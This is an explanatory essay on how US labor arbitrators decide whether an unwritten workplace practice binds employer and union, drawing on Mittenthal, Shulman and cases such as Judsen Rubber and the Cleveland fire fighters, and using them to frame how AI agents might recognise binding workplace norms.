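# Past practice in labor arbitration as a model for how AI could learn binding workplace norms

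## What is a past practice, and why would an AI need to recognize one?

In American labor relations, a past practice is a way of doing something that people at a workplace have come to understand and accept over the years, often without writing it down. Many practices are only habits, which an employer can drop at will. But labor arbitrators, the neutral people employers and unions choose to decide disputes they cannot settle themselves, sometimes rule that a practice binds both sides about as firmly as their written contract.

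Judsen Rubber Works, a manufacturer in Chicago, had a custom of this kind. Its workers stopped ten or fifteen minutes before the end of the shift to wash up, and every week the company automatically paid each of them a fraction of an hour's overtime, whether or not they had washed. This continued for at least 24 years, through several renegotiations of the union contract. The contract never mentioned the custom. Its overtime article provided extra pay for work beyond eight hours in a day or forty in a week, and for certain Sunday shifts. In July 1993 Judsen, citing financial difficulties, stopped the payments, though workers could still stop early to wash. The union filed a complaint within two weeks.

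The arbitrator, Edwin Benn, sided with the union. He reasoned that a genuine practice of 24 years was part of the contract, and he ordered Judsen to restore the pay and compensate the workers who had lost it. Judsen sued, and in *Judsen Rubber Works, Inc. v. Manufacturing, Production & Service Workers Union* (1995), Judge Castillo of the federal district court for northern Illinois overturned the award.

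Two careful people could disagree here. Twenty-four years of weekly payments are hard to dismiss as an accident, but the two sides had agreed on when overtime was due, and their list did not include wash-up time.

### How a dispute reaches an arbitrator

In such a case, the employer and the union have a written contract, called a collective agreement, that sets pay, hours and working conditions for a fixed period. Judsen's ran for three years, and the union represented about 110 production and maintenance workers. When workers or their union believe the employer has broken the agreement, they file a grievance (a formal complaint), and the two sides try to settle it in a series of meetings.

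The U.S. Supreme Court's *United Steelworkers of America v. Warrior and Gulf Navigation Company* (1960) describes one such procedure, at a barge company in Alabama. Employees first took a dispute to their foreman. Members of the union's grievance committee then met with the foreman and the master mechanic. If the dispute was still unresolved at the fifth step, it went to "an impartial umpire" chosen jointly by the company and the union. If they couldn't agree on one, they jointly asked the federal conciliation service for a list of names. The umpire's decision was final. The same agreement banned strikes and lockouts, and the Court thought this explained the purpose of labor arbitration, which is to replace a fight rather than to replace a lawsuit, as commercial arbitration does.

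An arbitrator's award is nearly final. A federal court will not overturn it just because the arbitrator misread the agreement, but can do so if the arbitrator was not interpreting the agreement at all. The Supreme Court set that limit in a companion case of 1960, *Enterprise Wheel*, which denied an arbitrator any power to dispense "his own brand of industrial justice". The District Court for the Northern District of Illinois overturned the Judsen award on that ground. It found that Benn had started from the premise that the practice was a contract term, had declared the overtime article irrelevant, and had never tried to interpret it. Judge Castillo accepted that an arbitrator may rely on practice, for instance where a clause is ambiguous or the agreement is silent, and he did not hold that wash-up pay can never bind an employer.

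Arbitrators generally agree that earlier awards, from any source, also do not bind them unless the contract or a mutually recognized custom provides otherwise, according to *The Common Law of the Workplace* (St. Antoine, 2005), in which members of the National Academy of Arbitrators set out their profession's working principles. Arbitrators do tend to follow a previous award between the same employer and union on the same clause, unless they think it badly flawed. Employers and unions with permanent umpires, as in steel and aluminum, often treat their own precedents as binding. Fisher Phillips (2010), a law firm that represents employers, similarly tells its clients that a well-reasoned award is persuasive but not binding.

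Arbitrators rely on a largely shared body of reasoning about past practice rather than a code, and they apply it with differences of temperament. They come close to agreement on wash-up time. If the contract is silent and a paid wash-up at the end of the shift has gone on for a reasonable period, St. Antoine expects most arbitrators to forbid the employer from ending it unilaterally. In the Judsen case, the company disputed whether the contract was silent, given its overtime article.

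### Mittenthal's definition and the Supreme Court's dictum

The standard account of the subject is more than sixty years old. Mittenthal, in *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, a paper he gave to the National Academy of Arbitrators in 1961, defined a practice as "the understood and accepted way of doing things" over a long stretch of time. He was condensing a longer definition by Sylvester Garrett, who chaired the arbitration board for U.S. Steel and the steelworkers' union, and Garrett's version helps with the word "accepted". It does not mean that the two sides ever shook hands on the matter. It means that the people involved regard the conduct as the normal and proper response to a situation that keeps coming up. (Mittenthal's test for this has three parts: clarity and consistency, longevity and repetition, and acceptability.)

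Many things satisfy that definition. Mittenthal's examples include scheduling, overtime, Thanksgiving turkeys, free parking and the number of foremen in a department. But he added that "the mere existence of a practice, without more, has no real significance." A plant may have moved its materials by hand truck for as long as anyone remembers, and the truckers may care a good deal about keeping the work, but it would be odd to conclude that the employer can never install a conveyor belt. Whether a practice exists is a separate question from whether it binds anyone. People who say "we've always done it this way" in a dispute usually want proof that the practice exists to count as proof that it is binding.

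Some practices are binding. By the time Mittenthal wrote, arbitrators had stopped employers from unilaterally ending paid lunch periods, wash-up periods on company time, maternity leave, free milk and, in a case at Phillips Petroleum, home electricity at a nominal price. Arbitrators also use practice to clarify vague contract terms, give content to general ones and occasionally amend clear ones, even when the practice creates no separate obligation.

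The Supreme Court had recently seemed to go much further. In *Warrior and Gulf*, a barge company had contracted out maintenance work while its own workforce at the terminal shrank from 42 to 23, and it refused to arbitrate the union's grievance. The Court sent the dispute to arbitration. Justice Douglas called the collective agreement "more than a contract". He described it as a general code for cases that its drafters could not foresee, with gaps that the practices of the shop might fill, and he quoted the legal scholar Archibald Cox's view that nobody can reduce the rules of an industrial plant to "fifteen or even fifty pages". In a sentence that unions have relied on ever since, Douglas wrote that the arbitrator's source of law goes beyond the contract's express terms, because the customs of an industry and its shops are "equally a part of the collective bargaining agreement" even where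 the document does not mention them.

Taken literally, that dictum would turn every established practice into a contract term. A dictum is a remark in a judicial opinion that the decision did not require, and the Court had only to decide whether the grievance should go to an arbitrator. In the *Michigan Law Review* version of his paper, Mittenthal wrote that the dictum "seems unduly broad" compared with how managements and unions actually ran their agreements. He also suspected it was premature, because nobody had yet worked out a coherent rationale for what arbitrators do with grievances.

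The broad reading creates a problem for negotiation, which Harry Shulman, the umpire for Ford and the autoworkers' union, had explained in a 1952 decision that Mittenthal quotes at length. Employers and unions bargain hard over details. If every practice ranked with the written terms, they would later discover that they had also unknowingly committed themselves to unstated matters that might be more important than anything they had bargained over. A federal appeals court adopted Shulman's argument in 1985 and read Douglas's sentence narrowly, as a description of the material arbitrators may consult. Benn took the broad reading in the Judsen case nine years later, and the union lost its award as a result.

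The narrow reading seems right. Douglas's point about gaps is hard to deny, but it shows only that something must fill them, not that every workplace custom does. The gaps may also have narrowed since. In a follow-up to his paper, Mittenthal observed that employers and unions had taken steps to put their obligations in writing, though he still considered practice a valuable aid in interpreting what they wrote.

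### Why arbitrators look to practice at all

Mittenthal's reason for relying on practice is that the arbitrator is an outsider. When the agreement leaves a question open, an arbitrator who answers it from a personal sense of fairness gives the employer and union a stranger's opinion. Finding out how they have handled the question themselves puts the burden of the decision back on them. Mittenthal thought an award based on practice was more likely to settle the underlying quarrel and be accepted by the losing side, because it reflected what both had found "proper and agreeable over the years." Alex Elson, a Chicago lawyer who commented on the paper, added that this approach softens the arbitrator's intrusion into a delicately balanced relationship.

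This is a good reason only where both sides shared the history. If one side did something for years and the other barely noticed it, or noticed and resented it, an arbitrator who declares the conduct binding is imposing one side's conduct on the other rather than deferring to both. The Judsen litigation shows how differently people can see the same decision. Benn could say that he was enforcing what the company and union had done for 24 years, and Judge Castillo could answer that Benn had enforced it despite the agreement they had signed.

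### The same choice for an AI agent

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as approving a request or changing a schedule, now also work in organizations that rely on unwritten understandings. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months, with its own account and access to the teams' chats, documents and bug trackers. They interviewed 17 of its users. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative, so it brought stale or speculative notes into discussions and talked about them, as one user put it, "like it's the law of the land". It tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. It gave a team the link to a colleague's unfinished poster, which was in the team folder, before the colleague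 wanted anyone to see it. These are recollections from one company, so they show what kinds of mistakes the agent made but not how often. None of them looks like a failure of raw ability, because the agent had the documents but misjudged which ones were authoritative or ready to share.

More written rules would help only so far. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that everyday practice only partly mirrors the regulations management issues. Mittenthal cited a University of Illinois study from the 1950s that found much the same of union contracts. Rules also tend to leave out exceptions. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) gives the example of a policy requiring staff to empathize with an upset customer before discussing a solution. Nobody wrote down the time when repeated empathy further annoyed a customer who wanted to know the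 refund amount. People on the team may remember that episode, but an AI working from the policy has to guess when to make an exception.

An agent that follows only the text will therefore break real commitments. Mittenthal imagines a plant where supervisors have always overlooked lateness of less than five minutes, until management disciplines a few employees for it without warning. He doubts that an arbitrator would uphold the discipline unless management had first given notice that it would no longer tolerate the lateness. Software that enforced the attendance rule as written would impose the same discipline. But an agent that copies whatever people did before does no better, because it will turn habits and errors into rules. If it learned from the records that workers move materials by hand truck, for example, it would object to replacing the trucks with a conveyor belt.

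Arbitrators have had to avoid both mistakes for decades, and they developed the doctrine of past practice to do so. Shulman distinguished practices by whether they rest on mutual agreement. Those that do may need mutual agreement to change. Others are "merely present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things", and management may change them as freely as it adopted them. A practice need not have been wise to be binding. Mittenthal describes steel agreements that expressly preserved established local working conditions, under which a crew of five could become binding even if supervisors had misjudged the work and four would have been enough from the start. An AI agent that found the original miscalculation in the files would learn how the practice began, but could not conclude from this that the company was free to end it.

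## When does repeated conduct count as a practice?

The test that courts and arbitrators tend to quote comes from a 1954 award, *Celanese Corporation of America*. For a practice to bind an employer and a union, it must be:

1. unequivocal;
2. clearly enunciated and acted upon;
3. readily ascertainable as a settled custom, one that both sides have accepted over a reasonable period.

The Supreme Court of Ohio adopted the test in a dispute over fire fighters' shifts, where the outcome depended on acceptance. Writing for the court in *Assn. of Cleveland Fire Fighters v. Cleveland*, O'Connor (2003) called the test the "predominant definition" and cited court decisions from California, Massachusetts, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

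The second element seems odd in a test for unwritten rules. Read strictly, it would require someone to have stated the practice, and most customs would fail. In *The Ever-Present Past*, a review of his earlier paper, Mittenthal (1994) observed that employers and unions never sit down to discuss most of their practices. Arbitrators seem to require only that people can easily recognize the practice.

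A claim of past practice needs evidence of actual conduct. In a case before the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2002), a sheriff argued that past practice barred the correction officers' union from bringing certain kinds of grievance. His evidence was letters from his own lawyer and a filing with the state labor commission. The court quoted the Celanese elements and rejected the claim because nothing beyond those assertions showed that the practice had ever existed.

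Mittenthal cited the Celanese award in a footnote when he set out his own elements: clarity and consistency, longevity and repetition, and acceptability. The two lists largely overlap, but the Celanese test is for whether a practice is binding, while Mittenthal's elements establish only that a practice exists. POAM's *What Constitutes a Past Practice*, a guide from a Michigan police union, blurs this distinction by crediting Mittenthal with a definition under which accepted conduct is "thus, mutually binding and enforceable". That clause is not in the definition he gave the National Academy of Arbitrators, and he argues against it in much of his paper.

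Garrett's steel-industry definition centers instead on the normal response to a recurring situation, and it sets no minimum period. Because the definition pairs a situation with a response, a full statement of a practice under it must include when the practice applies. The arbitrator Mario Bognanno used nearly the same formula. MAPE's *Past practice* (2018), a Minnesota union's guide, quotes him with approval.

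John Hogan, an economist who commented on Mittenthal's paper at the same meeting, wanted a practice to be clear, consistent, reasonably long-lived and mutually accepted. He then added a fifth standard by asking, "What is the why of the practice?" Mittenthal also thought one had to relate every practice to its origin and purpose, though he did not include this in his three elements. The Celanese test has no such requirement, so a custom could pass every part of it while the employer and union still disagreed about what the custom was.

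Other arbitrators have used different lists of criteria. In *Ramsey County v. AFSCME, Council 91, Local 8*, the arbitrator let six real estate appraisers keep their old vacation rates because the practice satisfied "mutuality, specificity, specific duration and reliance". Hogan doubted that any general list would help much in a contested case, since so much depends on the particular facts of that case.

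### How many exceptions are too many?

Nobody has given a number for how often people must follow a course of conduct before it counts as a practice. Mittenthal describes the two extremes and leaves open the cases in between. People who "invariably respond in the same way" to the same conditions may well have a practice, and people who contradict a course of conduct as often as they follow it hardly can. Fisher Phillips explains "unequivocal" as the way people "always or usually" handle a situation. A treatise by Hill and Sinicropi, which a dissenting judge quoted in the Ohio case, allows exceptions if they are not numerous.

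We probably need to decide which situations were alike before we count responses, because some apparent exceptions aren't exceptions. Mittenthal imagines a plant that has always punished fighting with suspensions of two to five weeks, but where everyone suspended had long seniority. The employer then fires a recent hire who started a fight without justification. The union can argue that this is too severe compared with the earlier suspensions, but Mittenthal would not bar the discharge just because the employer had good reason to be lenient before. Losing a job after one year is a different penalty from losing it after twenty. He follows the arbitrator Benjamin Aaron's advice to look at the cause of an inconsistency and not merely at the fact of it.

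Other departures are real but are breaches of the practice, which may still be a rule even if people sometimes break it. Neumeier (2023), in *Opinion and Award*, decided a dispute of this sort at Genesis Alkali, which runs a mine and several processing plants in Green River, Wyoming. The collective agreement required the company to make a reasonable effort to equalize overtime within each group of workers, with a spread of no more than 20 percent from highest to lowest at the end of each quarter. The union said that supervisors at the surface plants also had to call workers in order, starting with the person who had the fewest overtime hours. The company denied this. The union produced the supervisors' call sheets to show that they had skipped people, but this evidence could also weaken the union's case, because the union needed to show that the practice was consistent.

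Neumeier still found that the practice existed, based mostly on what people had said and done in earlier overtime disputes. In 1994 a manager answering a grievance had written that equalization works only if supervisors begin with the low person on the list. In 2009 the chief steward (the union official who handles grievances) threatened to request phone records. A company official promised to make sure nobody was playing games, and the grievance ended with a commitment to offer shifts consistently. After a complaint about assignments in December 2020, the company paid a worker to settle an overtime imbalance. Neumeier found no sign that the company had disputed the low-to-high order before 2021. She concluded that supervisors must follow the order except in special circumstances and returned the grievances to the company and the union to work out remedies.

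How people respond to departures from a custom seems a better guide than the percentage of times they follow it. If they explain a departure, correct it or pay compensation for it, they are treating the custom as a standard. If nobody remarks on repeated departures, the custom is probably only a tendency.

A practice can also vary too much to define. The Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), which reviews arbitration awards in the U.S. government, considered a case involving food-service workers at a medical center. For at least several years before April 1989, they had received some paid time at the end of the shift to wash and change. The arbitrator found that one supervisor had let this start and then continue "in varying form", and he denied the grievance. His main reason was that a single supervisor could not commit the agency, but the variation would have been a problem anyway.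 To win the time back, the union would have had to specify how many minutes the workers should get. Judsen's workers, by contrast, received the same fraction of an hour every week.

Hogan thought that when a practice is itself ambiguous, it is sounder to look for the most reasonable reading of the contract than to rely on the practice.

### How long is long enough?

Mittenthal called this a matter of good judgment "for which no formula can be devised", and the awards support his view. Judsen's wash-up pay had lasted 24 years. At a Veterans Health Administration facility in Bath, New York, firefighters had met training requirements through state-accredited programs for 22 years, and an arbitrator ordered the agency to keep accepting them. In FLRA's *United States Department of Veterans Affairs, Veterans Health Administration* (2024), the Authority let his finding of a practice stand but sent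 the award back because it could not tell what he was enforcing. Much shorter periods can be enough. The dissenting judge in the Ohio case cited a 1992 award from Detroit that recognized a practice only four years old.

Even a long-standing practice may not be binding. *Typographical Workers Union v. Bulletin Co* concerned a practice, about thirty years old, of giving senior printers consecutive nights off. The arbitrator did not treat it as binding, and the union sued. The company answered that the union had tried and failed to negotiate a guarantee of consecutive weekend nights off. If so, the union had acted as though it did not yet have the right.

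Years are a poor measure on their own, because the situation may have come up every day or almost never. Judsen made more than 1,200 weekly payments in its 24 years. Arbitration Matters (2012), a blog on labor arbitration, describes a severance dispute in which the employer had, for at least 18 years, required everyone who left to meet both an age and a service threshold before receiving severance pay. No employee had protested, but only two of the people who left in those years had belonged to the bargaining unit, the group of workers the union represents. The arbitrator upheld the practice, even though she thought the contract's language clearly favored the grievance.

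Mittenthal thought that one or two isolated instances could not establish a practice. The arbitrator had more than two only because she counted everyone, including people whose severance the union may have had no reason to track. She also inferred that the employer and union had meant to leave things as they were, because they had never negotiated the severance article. Without that inference, so few instances in 18 years would look like weak evidence of a practice.

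The Celanese phrase "readily ascertainable" may be the most useful part of the test here. On a natural reading, it means that a reasonable period is one long enough for an attentive person on either side to see the pattern. That could be months for something that happens every shift, or decades for something that happens when a senior employee retires. Ohio's version of the test drops the phrase and requires only that people have followed the practice for a reasonable period, which makes it easier to assume that an old practice was also easy to see.

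### How far does a practice reach?

An arbitrator who has found clear, consistent and long-standing conduct still has to define the practice. According to Mittenthal, a practice is "no broader than the circumstances out of which it has arisen", though people can enlarge it later in the daily running of the plant. If the afternoon and midnight shifts develop a way of assigning work that suits the particular needs of night work, that method does not automatically apply to the day shift.

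His harder example concerns a department he calls X. Extra work comes up there from time to time, and X's employees have always done it at overtime rates. Every time, the whole plant happened to be on a 40-hour week. In the example, the agreement makes this kind of practice enforceable. Then extra work comes up when the plant is on a 32-hour week, and the employer divides it among workers from X and other departments so that as many people as possible get 36 hours.

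The union says the practice gives X's employees an exclusive claim to the work whenever it comes up. The employer says it gives them a claim only when the work pays overtime rates. Both descriptions fit every past occasion. They conflict only in a short week, and this work had never come up in one. More examples from 40-hour weeks would not help to choose between them, and neither would consistency or duration, since the history is equally consistent and equally long under either description.

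The purpose of a practice can decide whose description of it is right. Suppose the evidence shows that the aim was to have the work done only in department X, perhaps because its people knew the equipment, and that the 40-hour weeks were a coincidence. That aim applies equally in a 32-hour week, so the union's description is right. If the aim was instead to give X's employees the first chance at premium pay, the practice doesn't cover straight-time work, because a 32-hour week offers no premium pay. Where nobody can prove the broader purpose, Mittenthal would adopt the employer's narrower description.

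That default makes sense if practices bind because people accepted them, since people can hardly have accepted an arrangement for a situation that had never come up. But the default needs a limit. Every new occasion differs somehow from the earlier ones, and anyone who wants to escape a practice can write that difference into its definition. By 1994 Mittenthal was describing employers who insisted on narrow definitions and then argued that any change in circumstances made the practice inapplicable, which unions resisted with reason. A difference should matter only if it bears on why people adopted the practice or kept it up, and the same holds for changes that end a practice altogether. So even someone who prefers narrow definitions has to answer Hogan's question.

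The scope of a practice can depend on place and job as well as schedule. At Genesis, the mine and the surface plants worked under the same collective agreement but calculated the overtime spread differently. The surface plants' chief steward left out hours for which a supervisor had phoned someone and got no answer, because he counted the call as an opportunity to work. He also left out all "preferred" overtime, the extra hours that go first to whoever is already doing the job. Managers in the mine did not try to deduct all the preferred hours. The company had a plausible explanation for the difference. When a miner misses a shift, the mine usually keeps running and produces less, but a surface plant without a relief operator has to call someone in to keep the process going. Neumeier accepted that a practice useful in one department may not be needed in another. She also said she had no authority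 to order the surface plants to adopt the mine's custom of reviewing overtime jointly during the quarter.

*Stanley-Boyd Area School District*, a decision by Wisconsin's public employment relations commission (WERC), describes an arbitrator's ruling in which job titles determined who had paid lunch breaks. Four of the district's custodial and maintenance workers had paid lunches by past practice. The union wanted the contract to remain silent on lunches, and the district wanted it to specify unpaid lunches for two newly hired cleaning custodians. The arbitrator found that the practice did not extend to the new hires. The district had told them their lunches would be unpaid, and those lunches had been unpaid for 18 months.

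The choice of boundary can even determine whether there seems to be a consistent practice. A clinic in Faribault run by the health-care employer Allina had been paying for certain travel time. In 2012 a manager stopped approving the payments because they contradicted company policy, supervisors had approved them in error, and no other Allina clinic made them. The payments would have looked like a practice to someone who checked only Faribault's vouchers, but like a local mistake to someone who checked all the clinics. According to Arbitration Matters (2014), the arbitrator rejected the union's claim that the payments had created a binding practice.

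### A practice and its results

People can also mistake an incidental result of a practice for the practice itself. Mittenthal imagines a plant with two electrical crews, one for existing equipment and one for new installations. Overtime on a job has always gone to the crew already working on it, and over the years the two crews have ended up with roughly equal overtime. If the installation crew then gets far more during a year of heavy construction, the other crew might say that equal overtime is how things have always been.

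Mittenthal would reject that claim. The practice was to let the crew on the job do the overtime, and the equal totals were a consequence, probably unintended. If a practice included its consequences, he argued, it would become much broader than anyone had intended. In this example, the practice would also contradict itself, since the company could equalize the hours only by taking overtime away from the crew on the job.

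Someone working from records could easily get this wrong. Payroll totals would immediately show the equality that resulted, but finding the rule would require matching each overtime assignment with the job in progress and the crew on it.

Equal overtime can be an obligation. At Genesis, the agreement required it, the steward audited the totals, and workers filed grievances when the totals fell outside the permitted spread. Nothing in Mittenthal's example suggests that anyone at his plant checked whether the crews' overtime was equal, or acted when it wasn't.

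## When has a practice been accepted by both sides?

People can follow a custom for decades without promising to keep it. A plant's day shift may start at 8:00 a.m. for thirty years, with everybody regarding 8:00 as the proper hour, without anyone having agreed that the company will never move it to 7:30. This makes acceptance the hardest element to judge. A schedule can show when the shift started, but arbitrators usually have to infer from behavior what people thought they were committing to.

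"Acceptance" can mean two things. Employees and supervisors may know of a practice and accept it merely as the normal way to handle a situation, which is enough for it to exist. Mittenthal thought a practice also needed mutuality to be binding as a separate obligation, meaning that it had to rest on the stated or implied agreement of both sides. Hogan called mutual acceptance "the crucial standard". He pointed out that an employer and a union in arbitration may agree on everything that happened and still disagree about why, and about whether it added anything to their contract.

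### Shulman's Ford award

The agreement that Shulman interpreted at Ford in 1952 did not require the company to maintain existing practices, so he looked to mutual agreement as the basis for treating a practice as binding. On this view, a practice does not become binding through age, and twenty years of repetition is at most evidence that both sides agreed to it.

Shulman saw two ways for a practice to arise without agreement. Some methods are "mere happenstance" that developed without design or deliberation. Others are choices that managers made for convenience at the time, using a freedom the contract left them. Neither involves any thought of a commitment for the future, so he distinguished present ways of working from prescribed ones. Where managers had used their discretion, he wanted arbitrators to consider their freedom to choose a method rather than the method they chose. In one of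 Mittenthal's examples, a company that has painted its plant in pastel colors for years can still pick another color scheme.

In a 1955 article, Shulman expanded on his worry about commitments that nobody had knowingly made. He guessed that many employers and unions could not sign a contract if one side insisted on a clause continuing every existing practice until both agreed to change it, or if the other insisted on a clause letting the employer change any practice the contract did not protect. Neither side could tell how much it would be giving up. If he was right, an arbitrator who reads either clause into a silent contract adds a term the negotiators would have refused. This objection applies to the employer's usual position, that nothing unwritten ever binds it, as much as to the union's.

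### What silence can prove

Arbitrators infer agreement to a practice from acquiescence, which means knowing of conduct and not objecting to it. Direct proof is often missing because nobody ever discussed the practice or, as Mittenthal noted in 1994, because the discussion took place so long ago that nobody is left to explain it. If only agreement binds, most claims of past practice would seem to fail without this inference.

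Arbitrators also draw inferences from silence at the bargaining table. According to Mittenthal's 1961 paper, the more common view was that when an employer and a union sign a new contract without mentioning an established practice, they have agreed to continue it. Archibald Cox would have presumed this unless the contract plainly provided otherwise, while Shulman wanted evidence that the negotiators shared that understanding. Mittenthal saw problems with both positions. It is very hard to prove that both sides shared an unstated assumption, but presuming they did comes close to adding a past-practice clause to every contract, whatever the negotiators had in mind. He suggested asking only about the practice in dispute, such as a paid lunch, and not whether practices in general continue.

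People also keep silent for reasons other than consent. Douglass Brown, who believed that silence did amount to assent, listed several in a paper from the late 1940s. One side may dislike an arrangement but have no better idea, or may want a change but be unwilling to give what the other side demands in return. A union that puts up with a practice for the length of a contract for either of these reasons has hardly agreed to it in Shulman's sense.

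In 1994 Mittenthal supposed that arbitrators would infer agreement to a longstanding paid lunch period but not to a longstanding 8:00 a.m. start for the day shift. He expected serious disagreement about a longstanding gift of a Thanksgiving turkey. All three practices could be equally old, known to everyone in the plant, and free of objections, so something other than acquiescence must separate them. Mittenthal acknowledged that the subject of a practice heavily influences arbitrators, as do their own notions of what is a basic employee benefit and what is a basic management function.

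A less discouraging explanation is that arbitrators ask what else could explain the conduct. Paying for lunch every day for years is expensive, so a company that does it most likely regards the lunch period as part of what it owes for the job. An 8:00 start can be explained without any obligation, since the shift has to start sometime and a manager free to change the hour would probably keep it. The turkey is a hard case because generosity explains it about as well as obligation does.

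If this is right, arbitrators should look mainly for acceptance by the side that the practice burdens. Workers can be assumed to accept paid lunches, but the employer may well have provided them without thinking it had to. When a practice burdens the workers instead, their acceptance is the one in doubt.

### Can the subject of a practice decide the matter?

Some arbitrators tried to turn these intuitions into a rule. One group of awards enforced only practices that concerned "major" conditions of employment. Mittenthal's examples include the Phillips Petroleum award on cheap home electricity, but it isn't obvious why an employee's electricity bill should be a major condition and a parking space, say, a minor one. A condition that is minor to most employees may be major to a few, and one with little effect on earnings may matter a great deal for morale. *How Arbitration Works*, the Elkouris'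 handbook, instead proposed enforcing practices that involve employee benefits but letting employers change those that involve basic management functions.

Mittenthal objected to both because the categories are so loose that an arbitrator can decide the case first and then choose the label, which supplies "a rationalization rather than a reason". Suppose an employer wants to reduce a long-established crew after an engineering survey. Deciding how many people a job needs is a management function, but the crew's job security is a real benefit to its members, so either label fits. Mittenthal also saw no reason for a practice's subject to matter if both sides had in effect agreed to keep the practice.

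Distinguishing working conditions from gifts helped only with bonuses and similar payments, and even there the results varied. Of five bonus awards Mittenthal lists, two treated the bonus as part of wages and three as a gratuity. He thought the distinction at least pointed toward the right issue, which was how far the practice rested on agreement.

But he conceded that arbitrators would infer agreement far more readily for a benefit than for a management function, so Shulman and the Elkouris "may well have something in common". The concession is reasonable if the subject of a practice serves only as evidence of agreement. Everyone in a plant knows that employers usually keep control of machinery and that unions bargain over pay, so silence about a practice can mean different things in the two areas. Better evidence should override that presumption. A written promise to keep a crew at five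 ought to outweigh any general view about who decides crew sizes, and a company that announced every November that the turkey was a gift for that year only would have a good argument that it never agreed to keep giving one.

The line between benefits and management functions can also move. By 1994 many companies had set up employee involvement programs, in which workers and managers discussed matters that managers used to decide alone. Mittenthal was not sure whether a new practice that came out of these talks would be supported by mutual agreement. If it was, the programs might turn present ways of working into prescribed ones. Whether there was mutual agreement would presumably depend in part on whether the participants had the authority to commit the union or the company.

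### Who knew, and who could agree?

Employers and unions can accept a practice only through people, and those who see it every day are often not the ones who negotiate contracts. Elson raised this agency problem in his comments on Mittenthal's 1961 paper. He observed that arbitrators rely on the action or inaction of shop stewards, who may have had little part in the negotiations, and of foremen, who may never sit at the bargaining table. A contract also often needs a vote of the union's members before it takes effect. Elson raised, but left open, the question of whether a few officials could change such a formally made agreement by doing nothing.

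Mittenthal admitted in 1994 that his original paper had overlooked the question of who must know about a practice. In a plant of 50 workers, the people who administer the agreement probably know about every practice and would find it difficult to deny having assented, but in a plant of 5,000, departments are certain to develop customs that those people have never heard of. If a department's own steward neither knew of a custom nor should have known, it probably lacks mutual agreement. Even if the steward did know, the custom cannot bind anyone outside the department. For a practice to cover the whole plant, plantwide representatives must have known of it or should have known, and plant officials cannot bind other plants. Mittenthal's general rule was that mutuality must be "coextensive with the breadth of the alleged practice".

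The food-service workers at the federal medical center lost their wash-up time mainly because a single supervisor had allowed it. Judsen's wash-up pay did not have this problem, because management could hardly have missed a payment it made every week. Mittenthal was surprised that employers and unions seldom argued about agency, even in cases that depended on mutuality.

The right people may know about a practice and still have reasons to keep quiet. Union representatives told Elson and his colleagues that the union had been ineffective in its early years, that employees had been afraid or unwilling to file grievances, or sometimes that the steward hadn't noticed the problem. Managers similarly said that foremen had gone along with a practice without telling their superiors.

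Elson described how this could hurt individual workers. A foreman applies an ambiguous clause, perhaps on seniority, in a way that disadvantages one department's employees. When the contract is renegotiated, the union's negotiators may not know about the foreman's practice, or may leave it alone because raising it could mean losing a concession elsewhere. An arbitrator then treats the renewal as approval, and an employee who had no part in the negotiators' silence loses out.

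Hogan added that unions sometimes let a violation pass because grievances and arbitration cost money, and that companies sometimes decline to enforce a clear right for the sake of good relations. He thought that neither side normally loses a right by not using it. If arbitrators gave this leniency too much weight, he warned, each side would have to contest small things to protect itself. That would encourage a rigid application of the contract, which was in no one's long-run interest.

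These explanations are easy to offer afterward, however. A union that regrets consenting has reason to claim that its members were afraid, and a company can usually blame a foreman. Such claims deserve more weight when evidence from the time supports them, such as retaliation against someone who complained. Without such evidence, long silence from a capable union is fairly good evidence of consent. Two judges of the Supreme Court of Ohio took roughly that view of Cleveland's fire fighters.

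### Thirty years of "arrowing" in Cleveland

Each year Cleveland's fire fighters chose one of three shifts. All three were 24 hours on duty followed by 48 hours off, with extra days off that brought the average to 45.33 hours a week. Since the 1960s the city had sometimes moved an individual's shift temporarily to balance staffing. An arrow on the schedule marked the change, and people called the practice "arrowing". The fire fighter worked the moved shift at regular pay, with 24 hours off before it and 72 after, or the reverse.

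The city and the union signed their first collective agreement in 1977 and renegotiated it every three years, but no version explicitly mentioned arrowing. In 1989 the city added language that might have permitted it. The union responded by trying to negotiate a ban in 1992, 1995 and 1998, and it filed its first grievance in 1999.

Here the employer was the one claiming a past practice. The arbitrator ruled for the city, finding that a seniority clause allowed commanders to change a shift selection for efficient operation and that arrowing was a binding practice, which the city had followed "openly and notoriously for more than 30 years". The lower courts overturned the award. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Ohio agreed that it could not stand, but two of the seven judges dissented on past practice.

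Writing for the majority, O'Connor read the seniority clause as covering only the annual choice of shifts. She held that arrowing violated the article on hours because it left fire fighters with only 24 hours off between some work days. On past practice, she went directly to acceptance, the last part of the Celanese test, because the arbitrator had asserted the other parts without examining them. The city argued that the union had in effect agreed by filing no grievance for more than twenty years. O'Connor answered that a union can disagree without filing a grievance, and that this one had shown its "complete lack of acceptance" by repeatedly trying to add a ban on arrowing to the contract or remove language that might support it.

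Judge Diane Grendell, dissenting from O'Connor's opinion, applied the same test and reached the opposite result. She found no evidence that the union had objected before 1992, although by then arrowing had continued through 15 years of collective agreements. In her view, silence through several rounds of bargaining showed acceptance unless there was a clear sign to the contrary. She quoted the arbitrator Samuel Chalfie, who wrote that a collective agreement "is not negotiated in a vacuum" and that people draw up their demands with unwritten conditions in mind. She also cited an award at Teledyne Monarch Rubber, where management staff had reset equipment more than a thousand times in eight years without a union protest. The arbitrator inferred that the union had realized it had no right to the work.

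Grendell then argued that the union's proposals weakened its case, because it had no need to negotiate a prohibition on arrowing if the contract already contained one. She reasoned that a sophisticated union with experienced lawyers would have filed a grievance in 1992, but this one waited another seven years. She also warned that the ruling would eventually hurt workers, whose unwritten benefits arbitrators had often protected as past practice. An employer that wanted to end such a benefit would now only have to propose ending it at the next negotiation, and could then say that it did not accept the practice.

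O'Connor described the union's opposition as a "continuing vehement fight", which may fit the 1990s but not the years from 1977 to 1992. She never explains the union's silence in those years. Grendell's evidence is weaker for the period before 1977, when the fire fighters had no collective agreement to file a grievance under. Her argument about the proposals also treats a union's doubt that its contract forbids a practice as acceptance of the practice, but a union can have that doubt and still refuse to accept it. The Bulletin Company's printers had reportedly sought a commitment from their employer and failed to get it, whereas in Cleveland the union withheld agreement.

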